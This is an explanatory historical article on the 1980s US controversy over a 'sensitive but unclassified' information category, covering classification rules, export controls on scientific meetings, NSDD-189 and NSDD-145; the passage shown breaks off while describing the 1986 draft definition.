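# The 1980s fight over a "sensitive but unclassified" information category

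## What lay between secret and open before 1984?

The "sensitive but unclassified" controversy was a dispute in the United States during the 1980s over whether the federal government should protect unclassified information on national security grounds. The Reagan administration issued two directives on the subject. The first, NSDD-145 of September 1984, dealt with the security of telecommunications and computers. The second, issued by National Security Adviser John Poindexter in October 1986, defined "sensitive but unclassified" information very broadly. Database companies, librarians, scientists and members of Congress objected, and the administration withdrew the 1986 directive in March 1987. The 1984 directive stayed in force until 1990, and the label spread through the agencies.

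"Sensitive but unclassified" (SBU) information does not meet the test for classification, but officials want to protect or withhold it anyway. The idea predated the Reagan administration. Several rougher versions existed by 1984, and one had already run into trouble because nobody could say what it covered.

### The classification system

Executive Order 12356, *National Security Information*, which Reagan signed on 2 April 1982, set the rules for official secrets. It defined three levels of classification by how much harm disclosure would do. Information was Confidential if its release "reasonably could be expected to cause damage" to national security, Secret if the damage would be "serious", and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". Officials could use no other terms for classified information, except labels that Congress had created by statute.

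Few people could classify information in the first place: the President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designated in the Federal Register. They could delegate this power only in writing. The official had to fit the information into one of ten subject categories, then judge the damage that disclosure could do. The categories included military plans, intelligence methods, cryptology, scientific or economic matters relating to national security, and a catch-all. The document normally had to show who had classified it and either a date for declassification or a note that the originating agency would decide later. Citizens could ask the agency to review the decision. Reagan's order also prohibited classifying information to hide lawbreaking or spare an agency embarrassment, and it exempted basic research unless the research was clearly related to national security.

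When Reagan signed the order, he promised that it would not permit excessive classification (Reagan Library, 1982). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, critics soon complained that he had expanded the classification categories, reversing thirty years of gradual narrowing.

That breadth makes any middle category puzzling. The threshold for Confidential was "damage", with no qualifying adjective. A competent official who examined a document and left it unclassified presumably did not expect its release to hurt national security, so why protect it on those grounds? Protection might still make sense if no such official had ever looked at the document, if it belonged to a private company and was not the government's to classify, or if classification would have imposed more restrictions than necessary.

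The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Congress set up and which reported in 1997, described the classification system as resting on three pillars: rules for identifying and storing secrets, rules for deciding whom to trust with them, and sanctions for people who break the rules. Under the 1982 order, a reader needed an official finding of trustworthiness (a security clearance) and had to need the information for a lawful government purpose. Violations could bring workplace discipline or criminal penalties under the espionage laws. Stamping an unclassified report "sensitive" triggered none of these controls. Unless another law applied, a person who passed the report to a friend had broken only an office rule.

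Classification also applied mainly to the government's own information. Relyea (1982) noted in *National Security Controls and Scientific Information*, a briefing for Congress, that people working without federal money had generally been free to publish what they found. There were two large exceptions. Under the Atomic Energy Act, data on nuclear weapon design was "born classified", whoever thought of it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the government could order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, and violators faced up to two years in prison, a $10,000 fine, or both.

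### Why "unclassified" did not mean "public"

Since the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, anyone, foreigners included, has been able to ask a federal agency for a record. The agency has to hand it over unless one of nine exemptions applies, and a requester who gets a refusal can sue. The exemptions cover:

1. properly classified records;
2. internal personnel rules and practices;
3. records that another statute keeps confidential;
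4. trade secrets and confidential business information;
5. internal memoranda that would be privileged in a lawsuit;
6. personnel, medical and similar files, where release would invade privacy;
7. certain law enforcement records;
8. reports on the supervision of banks;
9. geological data about wells.

Agencies could therefore legitimately withhold many unclassified records, most of them for reasons unrelated to espionage. But the Freedom of Information Act had no exemption for "sensitive" information. An official who wanted to withhold an unclassified engineering report because the Soviet Union might read it had to find an exemption that fitted, and often there wasn't one. William Casey, the director of the CIA, complained in a March 1982 interview that the Soviets were using the act to get American research. Congress could address this through the third exemption, by passing an ordinary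 law that closed off a new class of records.

Agencies had meanwhile been devising their own markings to restrict unclassified information, and in 1971 a House subcommittee counted 62 of them. The secrecy commission later pointed out that these markings had no explicit basis in statute and, unlike the three classification levels, no express authority from an executive order. Employees followed them in handling documents, but an agency could not deny a Freedom of Information Act request on the basis of a marking alone.

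An earlier attempt at a national middle category began in November 1954, when the Secretary of Commerce announced an Office of Strategic Information. It was to work with private groups on "voluntary efforts" to keep unclassified strategic data from unfriendly countries. According to Relyea, nobody clearly defined "strategic information", and the office's efforts affected scientists, businesses and the press unevenly and sometimes unfairly. Journalists and scientists complained to the House subcommittee that later helped to produce the Freedom of Information Act, and the office was gone by 1957.

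### Export controls and the law of September 1983

Export law was a more durable tool. The State Department licensed exports of weapons under one statute, and the Commerce Department licensed exports of "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses, under another. Both regimes also covered technical data, such as blueprints, manuals and software that someone could use to make or operate the controlled goods. The data did not have to be secret. Knezo (2003), in *"Sensitive But Unclassified" and Other Federal Security Controls*, explains that the State Department's rules generally treat disclosure to a foreign national as an export even when it happens inside the United States.

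In February 1980, the American Vacuum Society was about to hold a small international meeting on magnetic bubble devices, which store computer data, when the Commerce Department warned that discussing technical data with foreigners counted as exporting it. The organisers apparently faced large fines and up to ten years in prison if they went ahead without a licence. They withdrew their invitations to scientists from Hungary, Poland and the Soviet Union. Commerce agreed to admit scientists from China if they promised in writing not to share what they learned with nationals of 18 countries, including China.

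Before September 1983, the Defense Department might hold an unclassified drawing that no company could lawfully send to Moscow without a licence, yet have no obvious exemption to cite if someone requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress addressed this in section 1217 of the department's authorisation act, which became law on 24 September 1983. The section allowed the Secretary of Defense to withhold technical data from the public if it had a military or space application, if the department possessed or controlled it, and if exporting it would require a licence. Data that could already be exported under a general, unrestricted licence remained available.

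Congress created this middle category by statute and kept it fairly narrow. Existing export regulations defined its boundary, it applied to one department's files, and that department's secretary had to publish implementing rules for public comment. Congress had given the Secretary of Energy a comparable power over certain unclassified nuclear information in 1981. The provision for technical data remains in the U.S. Code under a new number, as *Authority to withhold from public disclosure certain technical data*.

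The Defense Department followed up with a marking scheme that went well beyond the power Congress had just granted. On 18 October 1983 the Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, ordered staff to put one of six "distribution statements" on new technical documents. Statement A allowed anyone to have the document, B limited it to federal agencies, C added their contractors, and the rest set other limits. Export control was only one of the permitted reasons for a B. Others included protecting a contractor's proprietary information and "administrative/operational use", which could cover a manual simply because it contained valuable technical data. An agency would still have needed a statutory exemption to refuse a formal request for a marked document.

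The CIA wanted more than the new law provided. Its deputy director, John McMahon, called the law limited in scope but "a useful start". He sent copies of it and the Weinberger memorandum to the head of NASA, and welcomed NASA's willingness to limit Soviet access to its "sensitive but unclassified" publications and software.

### Carter's directive on unclassified communications

A separate line of policy had begun with telephones. By the 1970s many long-distance calls crossed the country as microwave radio beams between towers, and anyone with a suitable antenna in the right place could listen. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), an internal history of the National Security Agency (NSA), describes Soviet interception from the embassy two blocks from the White House, the mission to the United Nations in Manhattan and residences on Long Island. The Soviets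 first targeted government communications, but in the early 1970s their interest began to shift to defence contractors, and they reportedly picked up information on the F-14 fighter, the B-1 bomber and the Trident submarine.

Secret messages were not supposed to travel over open lines, but people who worked on secret things also used those lines to discuss ordinary business, and that talk was the problem. President Gerald Ford addressed it in a 1976 directive. The directive's ultimate aim was broader and, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (2012), was "a reasonable expectation of privacy for all users of public telecommunications".

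President Jimmy Carter replaced Ford's programme with Presidential Directive PD/NSC-24, dated 16 November 1977. He told agencies to protect unclassified communications that "would be useful to an adversary". The Defense Department was to protect classified messages and unclassified ones related to national security. The Commerce Department was to protect the government's other unclassified messages and help private companies protect theirs.

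Carter's officials had not yet defined information "useful to an adversary" when they first met at the White House to discuss carrying out the directive, within about two months of its signing. The State Department's *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Subcommittee Meeting* record that they asked Defense and Commerce to define it jointly and to separate the part related to national security from the rest. The two departments had already divided responsibility for the information before anyone had defined it. The officials had not settled who would pay to protect it, either. They also agreed that secrecy was hindering their work, because the government had classified its evidence of Soviet eavesdropping and so could not talk frankly to the companies it wanted to warn.

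Department heads never received usable definitions of what counted as sensitive or as useful to a foreign adversary. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found in *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987) that this had "hindered significantly" the work of Commerce's telecommunications office. The office did run seminars for more than 1,500 federal employees on the weaknesses of communications systems. Defense and Commerce also failed to agree on a national cryptography policy and submitted rival proposals. Defense wanted to keep the existing controls on patents and exports, while Commerce wanted to minimise them. Budget cuts ended Commerce's role in 1982.

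Carter's phrase was hard to apply because it covered any information that somebody hostile could use, including railway timetables and harvest forecasts. Classification depends instead on the harm that disclosure would do to the United States. The phrase also lacked the rest of the classification apparatus, such as a named official who has to sign for each decision.

After Commerce dropped out, the Defense side continued. Two policies in April and May 1982 called for protecting sensitive unclassified traffic, first on satellite links and then on all transmission systems that government and defence contractors used. Neither policy included a way to pay for this protection.

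### NSA, NBS and the two meanings of "protect"

NSA took on Defense's share of the work under PD/NSC-24. President Harry Truman had created the agency within the Defense Department by secret order in 1952. It intercepts and decodes foreign communications, and it protects American ones. These two jobs conflict because foreign governments can buy any good code that NSA helps put on the open market.

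Its civilian counterpart was the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), part of the Commerce Department, which set technical standards for federal computers under the Brooks Act of 1965. In 1977 NBS adopted the Data Encryption Standard, a published method for scrambling data that agencies, banks and other businesses could use. NSA had helped test and strengthen it. An NSA official admitted at that first White House session that the public was suspicious of the standard because NSA would not reveal the classified methods it had used.

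The two agencies also had different customers in mind. The Office of Technology Assessment found that many businesses cared mainly about integrity, meaning that nobody had altered their records, and worried more about dishonest employees than foreign spies. NSA worried about foreign intelligence services. By 1981 it had taken over most of the Defense Department's computer security programme, so its interests now overlapped with NBS's.

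All of this work, at both agencies, was system security, which meant keeping intruders out of computers and off telephone lines, and keeping data accurate and available. It did not settle who should be allowed to read the data. Restricting access is a different activity, in which an official decides that certain people may not read the information even if they are willing to pay for it. Suppose the Agriculture Department holds crop estimates that it will publish on Friday. A password that keeps traders out until then is system security, and on Friday everyone gets the numbers. Now suppose a company sells searches of published engineering papers to any subscriber. Encrypting the line would not keep the papers from a Soviet subscriber, because subscribers are authorized to use it. The only way to stop that reader is to refuse the sale or remove the papers.

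PD/NSC-24 dealt with the first activity and Weinberger's distribution statements with the second, but officials used the word "protect" for both. A vague definition does much less damage in the first case, where an overcautious department head wastes money on secure telephones, than in the second, where someone loses access to a document they could have read the day before. That may partly explain why Carter's undefined phrase caused so little public trouble. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that such policies had barely affected private citizens or businesses outside defence until the 1980s.

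## Why did university research get a rule against a middle category?

Scientists were among the first people outside government to be affected by the change. After the trouble over the bubble-memory meeting in February 1980, officials kept intervening at conferences on unclassified research. Later that month the State Department refused visas to Soviet bloc researchers seeking to attend a laser meeting. By the autumn of 1985 the Defense and Commerce Departments had pulled papers or kept out scientists from communist countries at least 12 times, according to Physics Today's *Reagan issues order on science secrecy*. Reagan then signed a directive that made classification the normal way to control federally funded fundamental research and let agencies use a middle category only where Congress had given them one.

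### The San Diego meeting

The biggest confrontation came in August 1982, when the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers held its annual symposium in San Diego. Just before it opened, the Commerce Department sent the organisers a telegram warning that some of the talks might break export rules. The next morning, Defense Department officials called speakers to a hotel room and asked whether the department had sponsored their work and whether they had cleared their papers. Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* quotes one engineer who recalled that the officials never asked for a withdrawal, but that thinking about the penalties for breaking export law was enough to prompt one.

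Accounts differ on how many papers the speakers withdrew. *Physics Today* counted more than 150 out of 626. *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* (Ackland and Atlas, 1982) reported more than 90 out of some 500, and the Office of Technology Assessment later put the number at about 100. None of the papers was classified. Hajime Sakai, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts, had to drop two talks on government-funded work, although he said everything in them came from the open literature or his own experiment.

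The Pentagon said it acted because four Russians were attending. Stephen Bryen, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, thought the department had averted a "significant security disaster". A department spokesman told *Science News* that arms export rules covered most of the papers, so the speakers needed a licence to present them to that audience. He blamed the timing on contractors, many of whom had submitted their papers only two or three weeks ahead.

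That may explain the last-minute scramble, but it doesn't show that the papers were dangerous. Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, wrote in *What price security?* (1983) that many of them now seemed likely to be cleared and published in the proceedings after all. If so, the department had only delayed Soviet readers' access to those papers by some months.

In February 1983, an Army command labelled a paper on fibre optics in missiles, intended for a joint meeting of two engineering and optics societies in New Orleans, "sensitive" and subject to export control. The author withdrew it, the other speakers withdrew theirs, and the organisers cancelled the session. Yet the command did not complain when Hughes Aircraft used the meeting's exhibition hall to display a fibre-optic guidance system that might suit an anti-tank missile.

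Officials in these cases had a middle category in practice without having to define one. Export law was vague about which scientific talks it covered, and speakers who guessed wrong risked prison.

### The Corson panel's evidence

Corson chaired a panel partly funded by the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation. Its report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), came out weeks after San Diego. The panel's job was to weigh security against open communication in certain fields, review the existing controls and suggest improvements. Because time was short, it focused on technology going from the United States to the Soviet Union.

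Officials worried that the American lead in some military technologies was shrinking. Weapons increasingly depended on lasers and microelectronics that also had civilian uses, and the growth of trade and scientific exchanges during the 1970s had given the Soviets more ways to acquire these technologies. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the KGB's collection network to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner".

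As Corson described it, the panel's 19 members included a former director of the NSA, a former under secretary of defense, executives from high-technology companies and six current or former university presidents. All received clearance to read secret material, and six attended briefings at the highest levels of classification and reported back to the rest. The panel reached its conclusions unanimously.

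The National Academies panel found that the Soviet Union was acquiring much American technology, and that a significant part of this transfer was damaging national security. But when the panel examined critical losses, the government showed it no documented example that resulted directly from open scientific communication. The panel attributed more of the serious losses to legal equipment purchases, espionage, illegal exports and resale through other countries. It also doubted that Soviet weapons designers could make much quick use of American papers, because the designers were conservative about new ideas and Soviet secrecy kept them apart from the researchers who would understand the work best.

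This is fairly strong evidence, because the intelligence agencies had a strong reason to present a good example if they had one. It does not prove that nothing leaked, because basic knowledge is hard to trace from a journal to a weapon. The panel accepted that a substantial volume of information had reached the Soviets through open science, and it warned that the risk could grow as university work moved closer to manufacturing.

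The panel worried most about "know-how", the practical knowledge needed to make a technology work. People learn this by working in a laboratory for a long time, and seldom from an article or a short conversation. The panel was therefore more concerned about a visiting researcher who joined a project than about a Soviet scientist in the audience at a conference.

Controls could also harm research. Scientists who could not read each other's results would repeat mistakes and miss useful ideas, and good researchers might avoid the restricted fields, including those that mattered most to the military. The panel cited the transistor as an example of what openness could achieve, because free circulation of information about it in the early 1950s had helped to build the American electronics industry. The panel called its preferred strategy "security by accomplishment", meaning that the country should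 rely on staying ahead.

### A narrow gray area

The panel still proposed a middle category. It thought that the vast majority of university research should be open and that the government should classify a small amount. Between the two it saw a few "gray areas", where some control made sense but classification did not. Research could fall into a gray area only if it involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

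1. The technology was developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application.
2. It had identifiable direct military applications, or it had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
4. The United States was the only source of information about it, or any other possible source was a friendly country with equally secure controls.

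Most fields would fail at least one condition. Research on monoclonal antibodies was moving quickly, but the panel saw no way it could produce a significant military advance. Aerodynamic design had obvious military importance, but the science was mature and changed slowly. The panel's main example of a gray area was part of microelectronics, where campus research could lead directly to manufacturing methods.

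The panel's test was much harder to meet than Carter's "useful to an adversary" standard because it also depended on how soon the Soviets would benefit and whether they could get the same thing elsewhere.

In these cases, the panel wanted officials to use terms in the research contract, which a university could read before taking the money, rather than export rules. The contract could bar citizens of named countries from working on the project, though not from entering the building or taking classes. It could also require researchers to send certain manuscripts to the funding agency when they sent them to a publisher. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes but no power to order them. The government would have to keep a count of the restrictions it imposed.

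Corson saw weaknesses in this arrangement. Nobody can predict what a research project will find, so a contract might fail to cover the important discovery. Contracting officers might also protect themselves by writing in unnecessary restrictions. The government could not veto a paper, but it could still classify the research or cancel the contract, which made its requests hard to ignore. He thought people could settle most disputes by talking, as cryptographers had done when they agreed to let the NSA comment on their papers before publication.

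### Why the Pentagon gave up on gray areas

The Defense Department was already moving towards something broader. On 21 September 1982 Richard DeLauer, its undersecretary for research and engineering, sent the armed services a memorandum saying that every new or renewed contract for basic research was to require an advance copy of any paper. DeLauer stressed that the review was "for comment and not for approval", but it covered all the basic research that the department paid for, while the panel had in mind a few rare cases.

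In early 1983, a White House working group tried to write a policy for the whole government. It met as often as three times a week and wrote seven drafts, but it never fully agreed on any of them and broke up in late February. That April, a forum of university presidents and Pentagon officials endorsed the panel's approach to gray areas.

DeLauer co-chaired the forum but came to think that gray areas were unworkable. In guidelines of May 1984, he chose instead to have agencies label research either classified or unclassified when they awarded the money. According to Physics Today, DeLauer argued about the wording of a presidential directive "for the better part of a year" with Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense for international security policy. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, sided with the universities against higher barriers.

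The universities had considerable leverage. The presidents of Stanford, Caltech and MIT had warned that they could not accept contracts that required government approval of publications. Ackland and Atlas reported that major universities had also stayed out of a $225 million Pentagon programme on advanced electronics because it restricted foreign researchers and the publication of results. The programme's field was close to the one the Corson panel had picked as its leading gray area. If restrictions short of classification drove the best laboratories out of that field, they could hurt the Pentagon more than they helped it.

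A yes-or-no rule also makes an official think harder before restricting anything. Most universities would not do classified work, or would do it only off campus, so an agency that classified a project might have to find someone else to carry it out. Even Perle acknowledged that more classification would shut out people who could build on the research. An official who applies a "sensitive" label sees much less of a downside, because most of the burden falls on the researchers.

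Some research may be risky enough to deserve a little protection but not risky enough to classify. The drawback of DeLauer's rule is that this research would stay open.

### What NSDD-189 said

Reagan signed NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, on 21 September 1985. The directive applied to federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories, which it defined as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The term excluded proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, where companies or governments ordinarily restrict the results.

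The definition depends on whether scientists normally publish the results, whatever the subject. Work on lasers with military uses could qualify if scientists in that field usually published it. This spared officials from judging the military value of every project, but it left an unclear boundary between research and production. The Corson panel had placed its gray areas at that boundary, so some of the work that worried the panel would fall outside the definition, and the directive would not protect it.

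The policy called for the results of qualifying research to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, agencies were to use classification. Before awarding a grant or contract, they had to decide whether to classify the project, and they had to review it periodically afterward. The government could therefore classify a project that had begun as open research.

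The last sentence prohibited restrictions on "the conduct or reporting" of unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The Pentagon's 1984 version had included neither that exception nor the phrase "to the maximum extent possible".

### Did the exception swallow the rule?

Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, drew attention to the exception in a covering memorandum. He reminded agencies that they could still control unclassified information under laws that Congress had passed "expressly for that purpose". Physics Today listed four such laws: the Atomic Energy Act, the Invention Secrecy Act and the two export control statutes, which officials had invoked in San Diego.

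Critics thought this exception took back much of what the directive had granted. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called it a loophole and objected that McFarlane's memorandum had not mentioned the need for openness or urged agencies to be careful. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1987 that the directive had "failed to resolve the issue", because export controls, which had caused the original quarrel, remained available.

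Recent events supported this view. In 1985 the Pentagon began using its new statutory power over technical data to restrict sessions at normally open scientific meetings. Four days before Reagan signed NSDD-189, the presidents of 12 scientific and engineering societies complained to Weinberger that he had forced on them a new kind of session, "unclassified but with limited access". They refused to sponsor any more such sessions. If the government wanted to keep a subject from foreigners, they argued, it should take the subject out of public meetings or hold its own classified session.

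Lewis Branscomb, the chief scientist of IBM, was more hopeful. In his Physics Today editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, he argued that the directive gave agencies one clear way to restrict university research, which universities understood and could refuse. He also noted a "more subtle" loophole in export law. He saw the test as whether the Commerce Department would rewrite its export regulations to follow the President's policy.

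The directive did reasonably well on that test. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* explains that the Commerce and State Departments' export rules do not apply to sharing the results of fundamental research if the results are not subject to government review before publication. This condition gives universities a strong reason to reject even mild review clauses. A university that accepted the Corson panel's 60-day review could lose its protection from export controls.

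The critics were right that NSDD-189 could not stop Congress. COGR, an association of research universities, noted in 2001 that Congress had removed research satellites, their scientific instruments and the related data from the Commerce Department's jurisdiction, although nobody had revoked the directive. But under the directive, agencies needed a statute to restrict unclassified fundamental research. They could no longer justify a restriction by inventing a marking or citing a general worry about the Soviet Union. That was a real limit, because many of the earlier labels had no basis in statute.

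### From 2001 to 2026

The directive remained in force after the Soviet Union collapsed. On 1 November 2001, seven weeks after the September 11 attacks, George W. Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed that it "shall remain in effect" (Rice, 2001, *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189*). She was replying to a policy council that had raised concerns about export controls. Her assurance was interim because the administration was about to review the controls that affected basic research.

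The Defense Department reinforced the policy in memoranda in 2008 and 2010. In the 2010 memorandum, it told the armed services not to restrict disclosure of fundamental research results unless the research was classified. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) could not tell why the department had thought another clarification necessary. One possible reason is that contracting officers kept adding restrictions anyway, as Corson had feared.

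As of late 2026 there is no sign that any president has withdrawn NSDD-189. The pressure has shifted from what researchers publish to whom they work with. The Defense Department, now called the Department of War, reviews fundamental research proposals for the risk of foreign influence before making awards. It issued new criteria for these reviews on 9 March 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026). In January it had announced that it would not give fundamental research awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies, according to Defence Connect's *US Department of War moves to protect research, prevent foreign influence*.

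These reviews are easier to reconcile with NSDD-189 than the San Diego withdrawals were. A government that pays for research has to choose whom to fund, and turning down a proposal doesn't stop anyone from publishing. An award with conditions on collaborators is harder to reconcile, because the directive covers the conduct of research as well as its reporting. The Corson panel was willing to allow some such conditions, but only for technologies that passed its four tests.

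The Department of War has gone further with some universities. To stay eligible for federal research money, they had to audit their foreign collaborations, end problematic ones and report back by 31 August 2026. They also had to assess the exposure of "sensitive or export-controlled research". The "or" suggests that research can be sensitive even when export law does not cover it.

In February 2026, the Association of American Universities' *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats* reported that Congress was considering several measures to secure federally funded research data. Any that became law could fall within the exception for "applicable U.S. Statutes", and agencies could then enforce them without classifying anything.

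## What did the directives of 1984 and 1986 require?

NSDD-189 kept most federally funded fundamental research out of any category between classified and unrestricted. Other unclassified information came under NSDD-145, which Reagan had signed on 17 September 1984. It required agencies to protect "sensitive, but unclassified" information on their computers and communications lines, but did not define the phrase. Poindexter's 1986 definition covered almost any information that might matter to a federal agency.

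### How computers got into the directive

In the best-known story about NSDD-145, Reagan saw *WarGames*, a 1983 thriller about a teenager who breaks into a military computer, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey told him a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think". Zappone's *NSDD-145* quotes this account from Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*.

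CIA records suggest a more routine origin. In a note attached to the agency's copy of an early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), an official explained that Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite PD/NSC-24, Carter's directive on unclassified communications. The group first met on 29 August 1983, and NSA prepared a draft for it. The draft covered computers as well as communications, which the official thought "significantly changes the scope" of the policy. Both accounts could be true, because the film may explain why computers were added to a revision that might otherwise have dealt only with telephones and radio links, though the official did not mention it.

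The CIA disliked the proposed directive. Its *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24* warned that civilian agencies could lose the right to buy their own word processors and that the National Bureau of Standards would lose much of its role. The CIA also doubted that it was proper for a military agency to protect private data, and wanted the Attorney General to examine the question. In February 1984, it added that NSA's director would have a "predominant role" in the future of government computing (CIA 1984). Under Carter, NSA had been one of ten equal members of a committee.

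The CIA was partly protecting its own authority, and for a while it succeeded. According to CIA (1983) routing notes, the agency's deputy director got the draft limited to communications again. Then, on 6 February 1984, the agency learned that NSA had written a new version containing "all the things we were against in the earlier version". It was signed by "someone at the National Security Council named Poindexter", then a deputy assistant for national security affairs.

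The military was also divided over the plan. In April, Lieutenant General James Williams, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, advised the Secretary of Defense not to agree to a draft marked "Final", according to a CIA memorandum (1984). CIA officials also objected to that draft, because it said the policy would "initially" focus on telecommunications. They thought this left its later direction "completely open to the imagination". The word "initially" remained in the version that Reagan signed.

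### What the drafters cut

An undated draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), apparently from early that year, has the same title as the final directive. The drafters changed several important clauses before Reagan signed it.

| Subject | Undated draft | Signed directive |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that makes government information sensitive | Harm to "the national interest or the rights of US persons" | Harm to "the national security interest" |
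| Private companies' systems | The government "shall work with the private sector" to identify the sensitive ones | The government shall "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" companies to identify them |
| Approval of NBS computer security standards | Director of NSA | A steering group of senior officials |
| Security budgets | The Secretary of Defense proposes a single national budget | The Secretary reviews agencies' budgets and recommends alternatives |
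| Attorney General | No seat on the steering group | A seat on the steering group |

The first change mattered most. The signed directive required a connection with national security and dropped two broader phrases. "The national interest" could include the price of wheat or the reputation of the Postal Service, and "the rights of US persons" would have covered every tax return and medical file the government held. Two years later, Poindexter's definition restored most of that breadth.

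The undated draft had not assigned anyone in particular to work out which private information was sensitive, a gap that the CIA had pointed out. The drafters added this task to the signed directive, which required the steering group to identify categories of sensitive "non-government information" and recommend steps to protect them.

### The rule on sensitive information

The directive required agencies to secure systems that handled classified information by whatever means were necessary to prevent a compromise. They had to protect systems that handled sensitive unclassified information only "in proportion to the threat of exploitation" and to the damage that could follow.

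Protection was to be proportionate to the risk, so agencies would spend money where spying was likely. An office that discussed missile parts over a microwave link near a Soviet listening post might need encryption, while an office ordering furniture might need only a lock on the door. This was sensible for unclassified data because no agency could afford to protect all of it as strictly as war plans.

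The rule specified how much protection officials should give sensitive information, but not how they should recognise it. To qualify, information had to be "government or government-derived", and its loss had to be capable of adversely affecting national security. The directive's definitions section had entries for "telecommunications" and "automated information systems", but none for "sensitive", "government-derived", "loss" or "national security interest".

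Each omission left room for argument. A company that bought federal engineering reports and sold searches of them might be selling government-derived information. "Loss" might mean that a file had vanished, a spy had copied it, or the wrong person had read it. Reagan claimed in the preamble that unclassified facts can reveal secrets when combined, so an item did not have to look dangerous to qualify.

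The directive was less strict about private information. If a company's own data was sensitive enough to affect national security, the government was to help the company find and fix weaknesses in its systems. The government was also to seek the private sector's advice and make its security standards for federal computers suitable for companies to adopt voluntarily. The directive gave nobody the power to force a company to do anything. A company could still worry, however, because the steering group was instructed to "recommend steps to protect such information", and those steps were not limited to encryption and passwords.

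### The chain of command

The steering group was the highest body. The President's national security adviser chaired it, and its other members were the secretaries of State, Treasury and Defense, the Attorney General, the budget director and the director of central intelligence. The Secretary of Commerce had been responsible for part of this work under Carter but had no seat, although the group now had to approve the computer security standards his department issued.

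Below it, the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee (NTISSC) wrote the policies. Ten of its 22 members, including the chairman, came from defence bodies. *Governing Procedures of the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee* (1985) allowed the chairman to vote only in a tie, so the defence bodies had nine of the 21 regular votes. They could not outvote the civilians on their own, but they needed only two allies, and the CIA and the FBI were both on the committee.

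The committee's policies were binding on every department. Anyone who took part in its work needed a Top Secret clearance, with additional access to signals intelligence and satellite reconnaissance. The requirement had some justification because the committee also dealt with classified systems, but a librarian or crop statistician without that clearance could not even observe its discussions of rules for unclassified data.

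The Secretary of Defense was responsible for carrying out the policies and could set minimum security standards. The director of NSA did most of this work on the Secretary's behalf, under the title of National Manager. The director could:

- examine government systems, including civilian ones, for weaknesses;
- review and approve all security standards, techniques and equipment;
- assess other agencies' security budgets every year;
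- ask agency heads for the information and technical help that the job required.

NSA also ran the secretariat of the committee that wrote the policies, and NSA's director served as executive secretary of the steering group that supervised the committee. The agency therefore prepared the paperwork for both bodies.

NSA's authority had some limits. It could not monitor an agency's communications without telling the agency's head, or examine its facilities without the head's approval. The CIA had helped to write the second limit. In notes on an early draft, it complained that NSA was very aggressive about inspections, and had delayed a connection between the two agencies' secure telephone systems for several years by insisting on an inspection. The CIA's representative wanted such requests to go to the head of the agency, not to a junior official who might approve them without thinking.

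These powers all covered machines, budgets and standards. The directive did not allow NSA to label a civilian agency's report "sensitive" or stop the agency from publishing it. The concern was more about what NSA might do next, since it had a mandate to protect a category that nobody had defined.

### The auditors' warning

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, raised this problem nine months later, when Warren Reed, one of its directors, testified to a House subcommittee on 27 June 1985. Reed (1985), in *Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145 on Civil Agencies*, called the directive "a positive step" because federal computer security had lacked leadership. The subcommittee had complained about the lack of leadership in its own report of April 1984. Like the Pentagon, it was open to labelling unclassified data, and its report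 suggested that the government consider grading data unrelated to national security as "critical sensitive", "sensitive" or "non-sensitive".

Reed objected mainly that the directive had created a new category of information without clearly defining it. He warned that if the steering group interpreted the category broadly, it could cover the Transportation Department's records on hazardous materials, the Federal Aviation Administration's flight safety information and the Federal Reserve's information on monetary policy. Civilian agencies and businesses might then have to handle such information very differently.

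Reed also pointed out that NSDD-145 did not cover information that was obviously sensitive but had no national security significance, such as Social Security earnings records and the financial information held by the Securities and Exchange Commission. He wanted the administration to define the directive's category clearly and to deal separately with information that fell outside it. If the administration did expand the directive, he advised, it should expect political and social objections, partly because so many military organisations sat on the committee.

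Responsibility was already muddled because Congress had given the Office of Management and Budget general oversight of federal information policy, while NBS wrote computer security standards. NSDD-145 added a second set of supervisors without removing the first. Reed also noted that the budget office had released its draft rules on managing federal information for public comment that March, whereas the Defense Department had developed NSDD-145 inside the government. Officials who had worked on the directive told his staff that getting it issued at all had been "an uphill struggle".

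### The definition of October 1986

The steering group held its first meeting in December 1985, fifteen months after Reagan created it. It told the committee to write a comprehensive policy on sensitive unclassified information and to let agency heads decide what was sensitive. The White House circulated a draft on 1 July 1986 and asked for comments within two weeks. The draft is in a CIA file with the unrelated title *Letter to Thomas F. Connolly from William J. Casey* (1985). The CIA, which had fought the 1984 directive for months, replied that this draft was acceptable as written.

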